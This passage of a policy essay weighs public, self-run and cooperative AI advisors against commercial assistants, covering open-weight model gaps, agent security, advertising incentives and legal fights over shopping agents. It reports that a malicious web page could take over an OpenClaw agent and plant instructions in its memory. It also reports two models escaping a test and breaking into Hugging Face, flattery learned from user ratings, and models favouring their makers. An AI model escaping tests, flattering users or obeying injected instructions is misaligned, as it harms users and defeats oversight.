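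Krier's alternative is a universal basic allocation of computing power, which people could use however they liked. He prefers this in sensitive areas because officials wouldn't have to decide which services were essential, and nobody would need to inspect Ruth's questions. But an equal allocation wouldn't meet everyone's needs, because some people need more computing than others. Suppose the allocation let an advisor read 100 long documents a month. Ruth might use 20, while a neighbour appealing against a disability decision might need 300. Krier suggests that combining the same allocation for everybody with extra support for legal and democratic tasks where the constitution guarantees equal participation could work best.

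He also mentions "right to an agent" provisions, but doesn't say what they would contain. The obvious model is the right to a lawyer. A citizen could go to court to enforce a right, unlike a voucher, which a government can cut in its next budget. A benefits office might have to postpone a hearing until the claimant had an agent. But it would be easier for a court to check that the claimant had an agent than to check that the agent was any good.

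### What governments supply now

No government described here provides its own personal advisor to citizens, but Switzerland has come closest to building the parts for one. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the country's supercomputing centre contributed over 10 million hours of processor time to the model, and the board that oversees the federal universities also funded it. Sanders and Schneier estimate that the computing would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. About 20 researchers worked mainly on the model for six months, and some 80 others helped.

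Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has had more than four million downloads and at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino has decided to use it to translate administrative documents, including personal papers at its migration office. But downloads don't show how many people use a model, and the developers describe Apertus as a foundation for others to build on, not a rival to ChatGPT. Tan, Vincent and colleagues, in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, argue that releasing a model openly isn't enough, because somebody still has to provide the computers, further training and oversight.

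Public AI fills part of that gap by letting anyone chat with Apertus on its website. Its *About the Inference Utility* invites users to decide together what the standing instructions for Switzerland and Singapore should be. Commercial providers rarely share control over such instructions.

Malta buys its citizens a commercial product instead. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that people who completed an AI course from the University of Malta would get ChatGPT Plus free for a year, and that a public authority would manage distribution. The course takes about two hours, and those who finish it can choose between ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Copilot (Government of Malta, 2026), so the scheme works rather like a small voucher. By early November about 50,000 people had applied and 32,000 had finished the course. Those who finished make up roughly one in eighteen of Malta's population, which TechRadar's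 *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus* puts at 575,000.

The Maltese public doesn't know what it is paying. The economy minister, Silvio Schembri, refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI because it contained commercially sensitive information, and offered to show it in confidence to the opposition MP who had asked. His answer gave no price and didn't describe either side's obligations, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Citizens therefore can't check whether the contract restricts what the assistant may discuss. George Osborne, OpenAI's head of government partnerships, spoke of intelligence becoming "a national utility", but customers of a regulated utility can normally look up the price. When the free year ends, people will also find it harder to leave an assistant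 that has spent the year learning about them.

Other countries are trying similar schemes. OpenAI says it is working with Estonia and Greece on education. *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda* (Abd. Halim, 2026) reports that young Malaysians will get another 100,000 free AI subscriptions.

None of these governments aimed to give citizens an advocate against the state, but the bought assistant may still be more useful for that purpose. A Maltese taxpayer can presumably ask ChatGPT to help her dispute an assessment. ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that the digital agency Liip built to answer questions about Zurich, draws only on the city's official website. It can explain how to appeal against a decision if the city has published the procedure, but it can't use a newspaper's investigation of how a city office treats people who appeal.

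### Whether a public model can keep up

Critics expect public systems to lag behind commercial ones, and so far Apertus has. Schneier and Sanders wrote in November 2025 that it performed about as well as the big companies' models had a year earlier, which was generous. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was around two years behind the best American models. In a later article, Sanders and Schneier themselves compared its scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning with those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022.

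The gap looks smaller on everyday questions about public services. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* describes an August 2026 test in which the agency put the same 20 questions to two versions of ZüriCityGPT, one running the updated Apertus and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On a scale from 1 to 6, Apertus averaged 4.70 and Luna 5.15. Luna gave the better answer to six questions and Apertus to two, and they tied on the rest. Apertus did much worse at sticking to its sources, scoring 0.61 against Luna's 0.80, which is a serious fault in an advisor that explains people's legal rights.

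Liip doesn't present this test as a scientific benchmark. The Apertus version used weaker search software and read half as much source text, because Apertus cost about four times as much for the same amount of text. On the other hand, Luna was the smallest model in its family, so the test didn't show how Apertus compares with OpenAI's best model.

Apertus scored 6 when Liip asked in German how old Zurich was, and 2 when Liip asked in English. Liip mostly blames the search software, which matched the English question poorly with German documents. A service meant to treat everyone equally would have given worse answers to residents who don't know German well, and they may need an advisor more than their neighbours do.

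Apertus lags partly because its team, on principle, removed more than 2.5 million documents whose owners had opted out of AI training. This can't explain the whole gap, since a fully open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute scored about 8% higher on standard tests with fewer than half as many parameters. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy says Apertus also still trails other downloadable models at tasks with several steps, such as comparing and booking flights. That weakness would matter more for a personal advisor, because filing a benefits claim also takes several steps.

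The objection is therefore fairly strong against a state that trains its own model, but much weaker against one that pays for or regulates somebody else's. Singapore's government-backed project, SEA-LION, began by training small models from scratch and later mostly adapted models from Google and Alibaba. A government that adapts a company's model can offer its citizens a better advisor sooner, but the company will already have decided what the model learned.

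## The case for advisors owned by their users

Ruth may want neither a company nor her county to run her advisor. She could run it herself, on her own computer or a rented one, so nobody else could rewrite its instructions or switch it off. She could also own one jointly with other citizens.

### Running an advisor at home

An open-weight model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer set during training. Ruth would download this file and a program that runs it. She would also need an agent program to connect the model to her email, browser and documents, so that it could act on her behalf as well as answer questions. The best-known agent program is OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project in 2025. According to AI Engineer, its users can connect it to a model on their own machine or to one that a company hosts, and its memory stays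 on their machine either way.

That memory is mostly notes, and the program gives the model the notes that seem relevant to each question. On her own computer, Ruth can read the notes, correct them and check which ones the program picked. She could find out if it had picked the note about her brother's job and left out the one about her son's school. She could also replace the model and keep the notes, so she would lose much less by giving up a model she distrusted than by leaving a provider.

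Ruth would also write the standing instructions, and nobody else could replace the model overnight or stop it answering in the week before the vote. She would pay for the hardware and electricity, so she would not need an advertiser or a data-centre operator. She would hold five of the seven points of control: instructions, hosting, memory, payment and the off switch. The developer would still control training, and newspapers, banks and public offices would still decide whether to give her advisor access.

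She could rent a computer in a data centre to get more power for less money up front, but its owner could end the rental and might be able to read her notes if she hadn't encrypted them. She would give up much more by connecting OpenClaw to a company's hosted model. The company would receive each question, along with the notes selected to help answer it. She would still own her advisor's memory but not its model, which the company could change or withdraw at any time.

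### What agent advocates would need

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar make the fullest argument for agents that users control, or "agent advocates". They think these advocates could do more than avoid the harms of platform agents. An advocate could read a social network for its user and bring back the posts without the advertising and tracking. It could set up a group chat among friends who use different messaging services, so that nobody had to join a service just because the others had. It could also do much of the tedious work of organising users who want to act together. Kapoor and colleagues think this work is one reason such efforts seldom get going.

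They make three demands, beginning with capable models that the platforms don't own and affordable computing power to run them. A small firm could build an advocate on a closed model rented from OpenAI or Anthropic, but they consider this too fragile because the developer could change its strategy. In 2025 they also doubted that good advocates would soon run on people's own devices, so they want governments to help with computing power.

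They also demand common technical standards. Each agent would carry credentials identifying its model, the tools it can use, and the person or company responsible for its actions. Shared protocols would let agents from different makers communicate. Independent clearinghouses, modelled on the systems that settle online payments, would monitor agents' dealings for fraud and collusion and help people whose agents had been cheated.

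Finally, they want competition regulators to stop platforms from shutting out authorised agents, and they want governments to apply existing data portability rules to agents from the start. Without these measures, Ruth's advocate could write an excellent complaint to her electricity company but be unable to deliver it.

The standards could create a new point of control. If banks and benefits offices accept only agents with credentials, whoever issues the credentials can exclude an agent that Ruth has set up herself. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do one limited job. But payment companies also do a limited job, and a business can be in serious trouble if they refuse to serve it. Citizens would need some right to appeal the issuer's decisions.

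They take several objections seriously. Platform companies have more data and engineers, so their agents will probably be more convenient. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. A company that starts by serving users may later build a platform agent of its own, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that any agent is loyal. Their best reply is that an advocate can work across networks without anyone's cooperation, so its first user benefits before her friends join. That addresses one of the main reasons earlier attempts failed, but it doesn't stop a small company from later switching to a platform agent.

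Kapoor and colleagues assume that few people will build their own agents. Most would get one from a small company that uses open models. This would be much like ordinary competition, except that a user could keep her agent's model and memory if the company began acting against her interests, provided she had somewhere to run them.

### How far behind an open model would be

An advisor that Ruth controls might still give her worse advice. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He took the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the first date on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's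 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Most other measurements are less favourable to open models. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached that figure by comparing the leading open model in October with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had found a slightly smaller gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis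 of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not, so the larger figure may be closer to what users would notice.

A few months would hardly matter when Ruth wants a council paper explained, but weakness with long documents would matter more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how well two models find several facts scattered through about a million tokens (the word fragments that models read). Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. An advisor needs this ability to combine a fiscal analysis with years of notes about a household.

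These figures are also for models that won't fit on a home computer. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 550 gigabytes, while a top gaming graphics card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the overall leader on a standard index, and the best for a single graphics card scored 23 points below. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the real delay may be longer.

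Skill may be a bigger obstacle than money. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 24% named maintenance and updates as a problem with open models and 23% named the complexity of running them. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has little reason to exaggerate these difficulties. Ruth would presumably find running and maintaining a model harder than developers do, since they work with software for a living.

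### The security of a self-run agent

Someone who runs her own advisor also has to protect it. OpenClaw spread quickly in January 2026, often among people who hadn't set it up safely. By 31 January the security company Censys had found more than 21,000 copies exposed to the public internet, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. In March the journalist Brian Krebs found hundreds of exposed control panels that leaked the keys and passwords their owners' agents used, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Oasis Security that a malicious web page could take over an agent while its owner was simply browsing.

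An attacker who got in this way could read about Ruth's undeclared income in the notes. He could also add an instruction about the tax, and she would keep trusting the advice because she believed nobody else could change it.

OpenClaw's add-ons, called "skills", bring further risks. A skill is a set of written instructions that tells an agent how to do something, such as file an expense claim, and anyone can publish one. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied the public registry as it grew from about 33,000 skills to 65,000 in 91 days. Of the skills they could read, 85% contained text pointing to sensitive powers such as running commands or using passwords. Nearly 78% of all listings had no stars or comments, so there was no visible sign that another user had looked at them.

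The registry runs three automatic scanners, which gave conflicting results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills all three had checked. To check their accuracy, Xiong and Zhang had two experienced reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. Many of those skills may be harmless, since the reviewers flagged other concerns as well as malicious code, but installing a skill because a scanner passed it is still risky.

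OpenClaw's security has improved since. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits examined the program and confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical, and that the developers fixed those they could act on. Version 2.0, released in August, is easier to install. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that it also has a sandbox, a sealed-off space for running untrusted code, but that the sandbox is off by default. That is a poor choice, because the program increasingly attracts people who never change the defaults.

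Companies' agents have security faults too, as the Meta employee's complaint about Muse suggests. The main difference is who repairs them. A company can update every user's agent in an afternoon, while Ruth has to notice that an update exists and install it. She may have little time before someone exploits the fault. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, built working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

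The same result gives governments a reason to worry about open weights in general. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and nobody can recall it. But supporters of open weights can point to Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, which used an open Chinese model to defend itself when two of OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke in. It apparently did so because a closed American model's safeguards got in the way. Hall describes this incident in Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* and thinks nobody yet knows how to weigh the economic value of open models against the danger.

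### Values in the downloaded file

Ruth can own the file without knowing what the developer trained into it. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. With the data, she could at least ask an expert whether the model was trained mostly on the operators' side of the argument. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the usual definition of open source requires.

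A model can favour its developer even when users download it and run it themselves. Hall summarises a study by Lennart Finke and Stephen Casper, who tested 21 models on corporate controversies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more favourably than comparable ones at rival companies. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so openness evidently doesn't prevent this bias. A user who runs DeepSeek's model on her own computer can keep the company from reading her questions, but the answers may still favour the company.

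Retraining can change some of these habits. The company Perplexity further trained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original avoided under Chinese censorship. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as evidence that users can get around such censorship for now, but warn that this may not last. A refusal, which everyone can see, is also easier to correct than a slight preference for one side in an argument about taxes.

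Censorship is a major argument against relying on Chinese models, but avoiding them would leave users with far fewer good choices. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Mozilla says Chinese developers built seven of those eight. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban during the summer and decided against it. People who want to keep using the models can fairly reply that a copy on Ruth's computer needn't send anything to China. That addresses the worry about spying better than the one about slant. On the data-centre tax, though, a developer in Beijing probably has less to gain from slanting its model's answers than an American company that rents space in the county. If Ruth asked about tariffs on Chinese goods, she would have more reason to consult the American model.

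User ownership also depends on developers continuing to give their models away. They can't take back the copy on Ruth's computer, but if they stopped publishing new models, hers would slowly fall behind. They might stop for several reasons. Hall describes a case in which an anonymous operator's agent causes damage, and the victim, unable to find the operator, demands compensation from the company that trained the model. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform companies to write licences that forbid using their models in agents that draw customers away from them. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert thinks the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

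Recent news has been better, since Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. But Amazon also sells cloud computing, so it can earn money when people run a free model on its machines. A developer without such a business may find it harder to afford to give its models away.

### Owning an advisor together

Ruth could avoid much of the expense and work by sharing an advisor with other people. Suppose a server costs $240,000 and lasts four years, and electricity and a technician cost another $100,000 a year. The total is $160,000 a year. A hundred members would each pay $1,600 a year, while two thousand would each pay $80, if one server could handle them all. They would also get a better model than any of them could run at home, and the technician would install the updates.

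Such a group could take several legal forms. In a cooperative, the members own the organisation and elect its board. In a data trust, trustees manage information, or people's rights over it, for the benefit of the people it concerns. A data cooperative is a cooperative that mainly manages its members' data, and it need not offer an advisor.

| Form | Who votes? | Who owes duties to whom? | Who pays? |
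|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative running an advisor | Members, normally with one vote each | The board owes duties to the cooperative and has to face the members at elections | Members, through shares and fees |
| Data trust | Usually only the trustees | The trustees owe a fiduciary duty to the people whose data they manage | The founder, donors or organisations that use the data |
| Data cooperative | Members, normally with one vote each | The board owes duties to the cooperative, which manages data on terms the members accept | Members, donors or organisations that use the data |

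A trust would protect Ruth better than a cooperative if most of the other users disagreed with her. Trustees who showed her notes to the electricity company would breach a duty to her, even if every other user approved. In a cooperative she could vote and stand for the board, but the other members could outvote her. A group could combine the two by having a cooperative run the computers and a trust look after the memories.

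MIDATA is a nonprofit Swiss cooperative for health records. Account holders decide which research projects may use their data, and those who join the cooperative can also vote on how it is run. An advisor cooperative could divide decisions the same way, with members voting on the budget and the choice of model while each controls her own notes.

Common ownership of an AI model itself is rarer. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Under its licence, the recordings stay with the communities that gave them. Those communities have unusual power over the result, because nobody could have built the models without their voices. An advisor cooperative in Ruth's county would have much less bargaining power, because its members' data would help tailor a general model but wouldn't be needed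 to make one.

OpenClaw shows that a project can be open without its users owning it. When Steinberger joined OpenAI in 2026, he announced on his blog, steipete, that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain independent. The foundation is a nonprofit with its own staff and donors. But Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while working for OpenAI, which sells a rival agent. OpenAI's security programme also arranged the Trail of Bits audit. The audit clearly helped users, and there is no sign that these ties to OpenAI have harmed them. But if OpenAI's interests conflicted with theirs, users couldn't vote Steinberger out. Users who can program could copy the code and develop their own version, which is a valuable right.

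### Governing a model that members did not train

A cooperative couldn't undo everything a developer had done, but it would have more power over a model than Ruth does over Muse or Dots. It could choose among models, write the shared instructions and decide when to update. It could also test several models on questions members had donated and drop any that kept leaving out the benefits to schools.

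Open weights make such tests more trustworthy. A company can change a hosted model the day after an inspection, while a cooperative can check that it is running the same file it tested. The tests would still miss a slant that appeared only on questions the testers didn't ask.

The cooperative could also retrain its model, but its members would have to agree on what counts as a better answer. Suppose half of them are electricians who, like Ruth's brother, work on data centres. They might sincerely think the original model neglected their interests, and vote to train the advisor to emphasise local jobs. Ruth's advisor would then serve the majority of its owners rather than her. The cooperative's founding rules could forbid votes on political content and let each member's own instructions override the shared ones. Members should also be able to take their notes with them if they leave, since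 a cooperative can make leaving as hard as a company can.

Low turnout may be a more ordinary problem. People want an advisor largely because they don't have time to read council papers, and they are unlikely to have more time for a cooperative's technical reports. Most would probably leave the choice of model to the technician or ask the advisor how to vote. If they asked the advisor, it would be recommending whether to keep itself, so the cooperative would need to pay an outsider to run the tests and explain the results in a page or two.

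## Whether an advisor stays loyal when others pay its provider

The members of an advisor cooperative would cover its costs, so no outsider could threaten to stop paying because it disliked the advice. Companies that offer assistants to a billion people can't rely on their users in the same way. Many of those users pay nothing, so somebody else has to pay for the computers and may want something in return.

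### How assistants earn money

OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, and its strategy combines subscriptions, shopping, advertising and fees from companies that build on its models. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes to newer models and demand from businesses. By the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, but Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that this rate had hardly changed in two months and that growth had fallen short of projections.

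OpenAI has recently begun selling advertising. It announced its plans in January 2026 and showed the first ads on 9 February, to American adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. By the end of August, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Holiday shopping probably inflated the last figure.

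Even at $3 billion, ads would supply only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, or less than $3 a year for each of its billion or so weekly users. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year. OpenAI can therefore afford, for now, to keep advertisers from influencing the answers. But it could earn much more from each free user, and it has some reason to hurry. The Daily Upside notes that in April the company expected $2.5 billion from ads this year, and the later rates imply that it will fall well short.

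Its competitors have made different choices. Anthropic keeps ads out of conversations with Claude and promoted this in Super Bowl commercials. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, stopped running ads in February, according to the anonymous guide *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*. Meta says Muse contains no advertising, although advertising funds most of Meta's business.

### What an advertiser gets for its money

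In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will be separate and clearly labelled, that they will not influence answers, and that advertisers will not see conversations. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised not to accept money to influence answers.

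OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system chooses ads by matching them with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. During the test, it could not place ads near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. If Ruth asked how to vote on the data-centre tax, she should have seen no ad.

Ruth would have less protection if she asked why her electricity bill had gone up. The software might treat this as a household question and show her an ad for solar panels, although a full answer would probably mention data centres and the coming vote. If the provider earns money from household conversations but not from political ones, it gains a little whenever the advisor sticks to insulation and tariffs. Ruth would get useful tips but might never learn that the vote was connected to her bill.

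An assistant could come to encourage purchases without anyone planning it or any advertiser asking for it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most ChatGPT ad campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase. Suppose a product team is choosing between two versions of a model that give equally accurate answers, but the second suggests buying something slightly more often, so its users click on more ads. If the team considers revenue, it will choose the second, and after a few such choices the assistant will be mildly pushing users to buy things. OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for helpfulness rules this out, but users can't check whether the company keeps it. They can see only that the ad below an answer is labelled.

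In March OpenAI said that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them. This is good evidence that the ads don't annoy people much. But trust would stay just as high if the answers were slanted and nobody noticed, so it's poor evidence that the answers are independent.

Labels may also become less effective as the ads change. In January OpenAI suggested that people might soon be able to question an ad directly before buying, and by August it wanted businesses to reach users in "more native ways". Ruth could then be talking to her own advisor and a seller's in the same window, both writing in the same friendly style, and she could easily forget which of them had told her something.

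Kapoor and colleagues think an agent could manipulate people much more effectively than today's targeted advertising, which relies on statistical patterns across billions of people, few of whom click. An agent that had handled someone's email, shopping and worries for years would know her more the way a close friend does. OpenAI's ad system can already draw on a user's wider history with ChatGPT, depending on her country and settings.

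There isn't much experimental evidence yet on whether payment sways real assistants. Greenwood's agent resisted sellers' payments, but it had been instructed to be loyal. Finke and Casper's finding that models judge their own makers more leniently is more worrying, because those models favoured a company's interests with no advertiser involved.

### Commissions, business customers and investors

A commission gives the provider a more direct reason to mislead. Suppose Ruth asks her advisor to buy a kettle. One shop sells it for $36 and pays the provider 3% of the price, while another sells the same kettle for $40 and pays 10%. The provider would earn $1.08 from the first shop and $4 from the second. If the advisor picks the second shop, Ruth pays $4 more and the provider earns $2.92 more.

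She would notice only if she searched for the kettle herself, the chore she wanted to avoid. Kapoor and colleagues expect users to check less as they hand over everyday purchases, leaving platforms freer to favour their own products, their advertisers or sellers who share revenue with them. A provider could remove much of the temptation by charging every shop the same fee per order or by passing the commission on to the user.

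The same arrangement could cover not only kettles but also lawyers, energy contracts and political donations. If a provider took a percentage of every donation its advisors arranged, it would gain by having them recommend donating, particularly to campaigns that accepted its payment system. It would earn nothing if an advisor told Ruth to attend a public meeting instead.

Business customers create a less obvious conflict. Imagine that Ruth's electricity company spends $5 million a year on her provider's products, and she asks her advisor to write a complaint about her bill. The provider would rather not upset such a large customer. If the advisor softened the letter slightly, Ruth would probably think it was being polite.

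It would be hard to run a business this way, though. A provider with thousands of corporate customers can't easily adjust its model to suit each of them, and one leaked instruction would alarm the rest, who would wonder whether their rivals had bought similar favours. I worry more about interests that many large customers share with the provider. If everyone who influences the model already thinks the data-centre tax is a bad idea, the model could end up biased against it without anyone writing an instruction.

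Investors usually care whether revenue will grow, not what an advisor says about a kettle or a tax. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) describes pressure on OpenAI to justify a valuation of $852 billion, about 17 times its current annualized revenue, before an expected stock market listing. The company also projected capital spending of $115 billion by 2029.

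Investors' money lets a provider offer a good free advisor at a loss, without ads, and promise to keep it that way. The conflict comes later, when investors want their return and users have years of memories stored with the company. The wording of the promise then matters. OpenAI has committed to always offering at least one paid plan without ads, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that it could still put ads in other paid plans. A stock market listing might help users a little, because OpenAI would have to publish accounts showing how much it depended on advertising.

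### Flattery and the paying user

Even a subscription, which seems to avoid these problems by making the user the customer, may reward a provider for flattery. A subscriber keeps paying for an advisor she likes, and she may like one that tells her she is right.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. People tend to give better ratings to answers that agree with them. If a developer trains its model to get better ratings, the model agrees with people more and the ratings rise again, so the product seems to be improving to anyone watching the ratings.

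Suppose Ruth tells her advisor that she is leaning against the tax because of her brother's job. A flattering advisor praises her for thinking about her family and gives her two more reasons to oppose it. Her neighbour, who is leaning the other way, gets praise for thinking about the school. Both women would go to the polls more certain but no better informed. The result of the vote might not change, and someone comparing all the answers in the county wouldn't find a bias towards either side.

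Flattery is harder for a user to suspect than a sponsored slant because it feels like good advice. The provider also has a reason to allow it, since Ruth might cancel her subscription if her advisor argued with her. Kapoor and colleagues warn that agents could also shape people's tastes and decisions by approving of some and disapproving of others. Users complained about the 2025 update because its flattery was so blatant, but they might have enjoyed a milder version for years.

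OpenAI says that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. That is a sensible rule against designs that keep people talking, but a company can still aim for renewals or weekly users, and flattery may raise those too. The provider's incentives also depend on how it charges. Every long conversation costs it money, so under a flat monthly fee it gains if people keep paying but ask for little, while if it sells credits it gains when tasks take longer. Both incentives now apply to some extent at OpenAI. In November the company corrected a billing mistake and told subscribers that they would reach their limits on its strongest model 40% faster, which Ammon News says may push some to buy more credits.

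Under a credit system, if an advisor read five more reports about the tax, Ruth might not be able to tell whether it was being diligent or running up the bill. Clients have the same problem with lawyers who charge by the hour. A loyal advisor could tell her what the extra reading would cost and which questions it might settle, then let her decide.

### Whether a website can refuse the user's agent

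A platform that can block users' own agents can also demand something in return for access. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is an early test of how much platforms can restrict these agents.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued, alleging that the agent didn't identify itself as an AI and that Perplexity was breaking federal and California laws against hacking. On 9 March 2026 a district court barred the agent from Amazon's site, even where customers had given it access to their accounts. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban.

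*Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains the court's reasoning. The federal law applies to anyone who "accesses" a computer without permission. Perplexity's agent takes screenshots of the browser on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's machine then contacts Amazon. The court therefore held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the agent's help, and that Perplexity hadn't. EFF, a digital rights group, had argued the same in a brief to the court.

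The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including the possibility that the agent would not find a customer the best price. They said the ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

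The ruling helps some advisors more than others. Dots and Muse run on cloud computers, which may contact a website without going through the user's machine, and Cooley warns that such agents face greater legal risk. An advisor on Ruth's own computer would be in a stronger legal position, an argument for user ownership that its supporters seldom make.

The court also left Amazon free to rely on its contract with customers, and Amazon soon did. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers saw a message saying that unauthorised agents broke the conditions those customers had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by data from its own servers. The accusation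 could be important if it concerns how the agent reaches Amazon, because the ruling depended on that.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery company is a separate business that wants to resell the restaurant's meals. Ruth already has an Amazon account, and an agent using it is more like a friend she has sent with a shopping list. Amazon has better arguments about security. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent can't see passwords or payment methods.

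Amazon objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shop. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Perplexity had earlier complained of "the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards" its customers with. Agents that help shoppers by ignoring promoted products hurt shops that make money from promotion.

Companies in this position could settle at the user's expense. A provider might get its agents into a large shop by agreeing to show promoted products first or to share its commissions. The user would be pleased that her agent now worked there and wouldn't know what her provider had agreed to in return. Amazon and Meta already do business together, so they have plenty to trade. Ruth could shop elsewhere, but she would have no other office to go to if the conditions of use at her benefits office kept her advisor out.

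### When the provider goes bankrupt

A provider can also run out of money, and its creditors will want whatever it can sell. Character.AI, which let people talk to invented companions and had once been worth more than $1 billion, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Many people had told its characters things they might not have told a friend, and 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats.

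In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which a court must still approve. Character.AI says the service will keep running and that users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

This may suit many adult users, since someone who has talked to the same companion for two years probably doesn't want a court to delete it. But they will now depend on a different company from the one they confided in, and it may have different plans for earning its money back. OpenAI's promise never to sell users' data to advertisers might not cover this situation, because the buyer of a whole business needn't be an advertiser.

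A personal AI advisor would hold more sensitive material, such as Ruth's undeclared income, her dispute with the electricity company and how she means to vote. If the provider went bankrupt, she would at least hear about the sale, whereas she might not notice a slanted answer, but she might have little time to act. She would be safest if the provider had never been able to read her notes, because she kept them at home or held the only encryption key. A right to delete everything before a sale would also help, if the company told her in time and actually deleted it.

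### How much a provider has to lose

Providers reply that betraying their users would be foolish because trust is their main asset. OpenAI says it puts trust ahead of revenue, and Zuckerberg's case for loyal agents also depends on trust. Shahidi and colleagues agree that people will look for faithful agents as well as capable ones, but are less sure how much anyone will pay for them.

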